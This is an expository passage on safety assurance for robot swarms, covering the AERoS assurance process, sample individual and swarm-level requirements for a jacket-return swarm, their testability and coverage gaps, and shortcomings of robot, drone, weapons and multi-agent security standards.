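An assurance case is a structured argument that connects each safety claim to the evidence for it. *AERoS* (Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues, 2023) adapts guidance for machine-learning systems to robot swarms. Its process has six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, choosing test data and measures, designing the behavior, verifying it, and deploying it. Developers return to earlier stages when they find a problem.

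The example is a swarm that stores and returns jackets at events with 50 to 10,000 guests. Some of the sample requirements apply to individual robots, and others apply only to the swarm as a whole.

| Each robot | The whole swarm |
|---|---|
| Moves at least every 100 seconds when outside the delivery area | Has fewer than 10 percent of its robots standing still there at any time |
| Stays below 0.25 meters per second within 3 meters of a guest | Comes within 2 meters of people fewer than 10 times in total per 1,000 seconds |
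| Weighs less than 3 kilograms | Has fewer than five robots asking trained staff for help at once |

The difference between each robot's requirement and the swarm's limit matters when robots block each other. If 40 of 100 robots stood in a doorway for 90 seconds, each would still meet its own requirement to keep moving, but the swarm would break its limit.

Abeywickrama and colleagues also set requirements for a partly broken swarm. For example, if 10 percent of the robots lose all communication, the number standing still must not rise by 10 percent or more. During trials in realistic conditions, the operator must be able to shut down the entire swarm in an emergency.

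Some of the limits would be hard to test. One allows serious collisions to increase by less than 0.1 percent when a tenth of the robots can't communicate. If this means a relative increase, and a healthy swarm had one such collision every ten days, the limit would allow less than one extra collision in 10,000 days, which no practical trial could measure.

The sample requirements also leave out the failures that matter most in task allocation. They cover broken radios and motors but not robots that send false information, and none limits the number of jackets that are never returned. A swarm could meet them all by driving carefully, even if it returned no jackets. Developers could track the delivery rate as a separate performance measure, but an allocator under attack needs a firm limit on failures. For example, a requirement could be that, with any one of 20 robots compromised, at most 2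 percent of urgent tasks expire and no recipient gets the same delivery twice.

The evidence for the process is limited. One safety engineer reviewed the sample requirements, and the team checked nearly all of them in a simulated room of 4 by 4 meters, far smaller than a venue for thousands of guests. The team left a worked example of the entire process for later. *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* takes its requirements from AERoS and criticizes earlier verification work for not basing formal models on data from simulations.

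### Rules written for single machines

Abeywickrama and colleagues found that the ISO standards for industrial and service robots covered individual robots, but not safety problems that arise from a swarm's combined behavior. A manufacturer could therefore certify every robot that jammed the doorway, but these standards would not cover the jam itself.

Rules for drones and weapons have had similar gaps. The US rule for small drones that took effect in 2016 limited pilots without a waiver to one drone at a time. That restricts the pilot's workload but doesn't test how drones behave together. The January 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires realistic testing of autonomous weapon systems, including against opponents who adapt. This is closer to the testing an allocator needs, because testers can't rely on random faults alone. But the directive sets no numerical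 limit on how far a team's performance may fall when some members lose contact or turn hostile.

Guidance for software agents is newer but also incomplete. Nguyen and colleagues scored 16 security frameworks against their list of 193 threats to multi-agent systems. They used a three-point scale and expected an average of at least 2, but the average for threats that arise because agents behave unpredictably was 1.23. Five threats had no coverage in any framework.
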